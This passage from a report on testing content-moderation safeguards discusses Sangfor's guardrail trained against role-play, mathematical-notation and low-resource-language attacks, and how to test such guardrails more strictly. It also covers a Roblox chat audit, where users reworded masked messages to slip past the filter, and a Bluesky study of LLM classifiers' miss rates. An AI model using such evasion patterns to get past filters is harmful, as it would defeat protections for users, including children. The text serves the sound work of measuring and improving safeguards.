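These sets contain no harmless prompts, so they don't provide a false-positive rate. Sangfor's own test sets do contain them, and after the role-play round, the guardrail wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless role-play prompts, down from 67% for the original version. The 67% figure is inflated because the company deliberately included harmless prompts that the guardrail had wrongly flagged. Sangfor also seems to have used its test sets to decide when a version was ready for release, which would make the final scores somewhat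 better than the guardrail's real performance.

A stricter test would withhold a whole technique. For mathematical notation, the team would leave out the staff's examples, the 4,000 generated ones, and any similar prompts among the roughly 200,000 records used to train the original version. It would also keep the technique out of release decisions, and otherwise follow the usual leave-one-family-out procedure. Withholding all three techniques at once would show how the guardrail performs without training on any of them.

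This test would be practical for Sangfor because each version already starts from the same base. Training takes about six hours on eight graphics processors. Sangfor would train three models, each with one of the three techniques withheld, and one comparison model on everything. With five seeds for each model, that would take 20 runs, or about five days.

In the first two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little available text. Two attempts to deal with it failed. Ming and colleagues blame the models that write the training examples, which are weak in such languages.

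The results also don't automatically transfer to social media. On random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard, a model specialised in screening chatbot conversations, had an F1 score of only 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from.

### Field evidence from Roblox and Bluesky

Field data show what users actually try, whereas in a laboratory test the evaluator chooses the attacks. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied a gaming platform popular with children. The researchers recorded public chat in four games for 336 hours during 2024 and 2025, and used text recognition to extract 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox's filter replaces blocked text with hash marks, which appeared in 88,273 of the messages.

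The team grouped the messages into conversations of 50 lines and had a language model pick out those that looked unsafe. People then reviewed some of these conversations until they stopped finding new patterns. They found harassment, sexual content, grooming and other serious violations that the filter had let through. They also read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages the filter had repeatedly masked, and saw that many of these users changed their wording to get past it.

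These observations can improve laboratory tests. Users could see at once what the filter had blocked and try again, so a realistic test should allow several attempts. Some harm became apparent only over several messages, which a test of single messages would miss. A small number of users sent most of the masked messages, so a team that samples real messages should treat those from one user as related when it calculates a margin of error.

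The audit doesn't yield an evasion rate, which would require both the number of unsafe messages that got through and the number that users tried to send. The first number is uncertain because, in a hand-labelled sample, the language model found only 71% of the unsafe conversations, and only 31% of the conversations it flagged were unsafe. The reviewers were looking for new patterns, not estimating a total. Kaushik and colleagues describe their findings as a lower bound and warn against treating the counts as exact.

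The number of attempts is unknown because outsiders can't read the masked text, some of which may have been harmless. Suppose 10,000 unsafe messages got through. The evasion rate would be 10% if all 88,273 masked messages were also unsafe, but 53% if only a tenth of them were.

Bluesky makes its posts and moderation labels public, so outsiders can count both the violations and the misses. Majumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 posts at random. Two researchers labelled each one under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 2.7% of the posts unsafe. The next table compares Bluesky's own moderation with three language models that had the full policy:

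| System | Unsafe posts missed | Flagged posts that were safe |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 88% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 33% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 | 33% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 | 42% | 69% |

The percentages imply that this comparison included only about 24 unsafe posts, of which Bluesky caught three and Gemini caught 16. The 95% Wilson intervals for the share missed are therefore wide, at 69% to 96% for Bluesky and 18% to 53% for Gemini. Gemini also flagged about 13 safe posts in the sample, or roughly 13,000 for every million posts, while Bluesky flagged none, so the two systems weren't operating at the same false-positive rate. Most of the people who wrote the unsafe posts probably weren't deliberately trying to evade detection.

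The study also shows that measured error rates depend heavily on the choice of test posts. Gemini missed 33% of unsafe posts in the random sample, 13% among posts that resembled moderated ones, and only 3% among posts that Bluesky had already moderated. A benchmark built from moderated posts would have understated Gemini's miss rate in the random sample by a factor of about ten. None of the models flagged any of 1,000 safe posts from verified organisations such as universities and news outlets, although they all flagged some safe posts in the random sample.

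Random sampling requires a lot of labelling when violations are rare. To estimate a miss rate of about 33% to within five points, a team needs roughly 340 unsafe posts, which means labelling about 13,000 random ones. It can reduce the work by labelling a larger share of the posts that a classifier scores as likely violations and weighting the results. It still has to label many low-scoring posts, because if it labels only one in 1,000 of them, each violation it finds there counts as 1,000 misses in the estimate. Roblox could apply the same method to messages as users typed them, before the filter masks anything.
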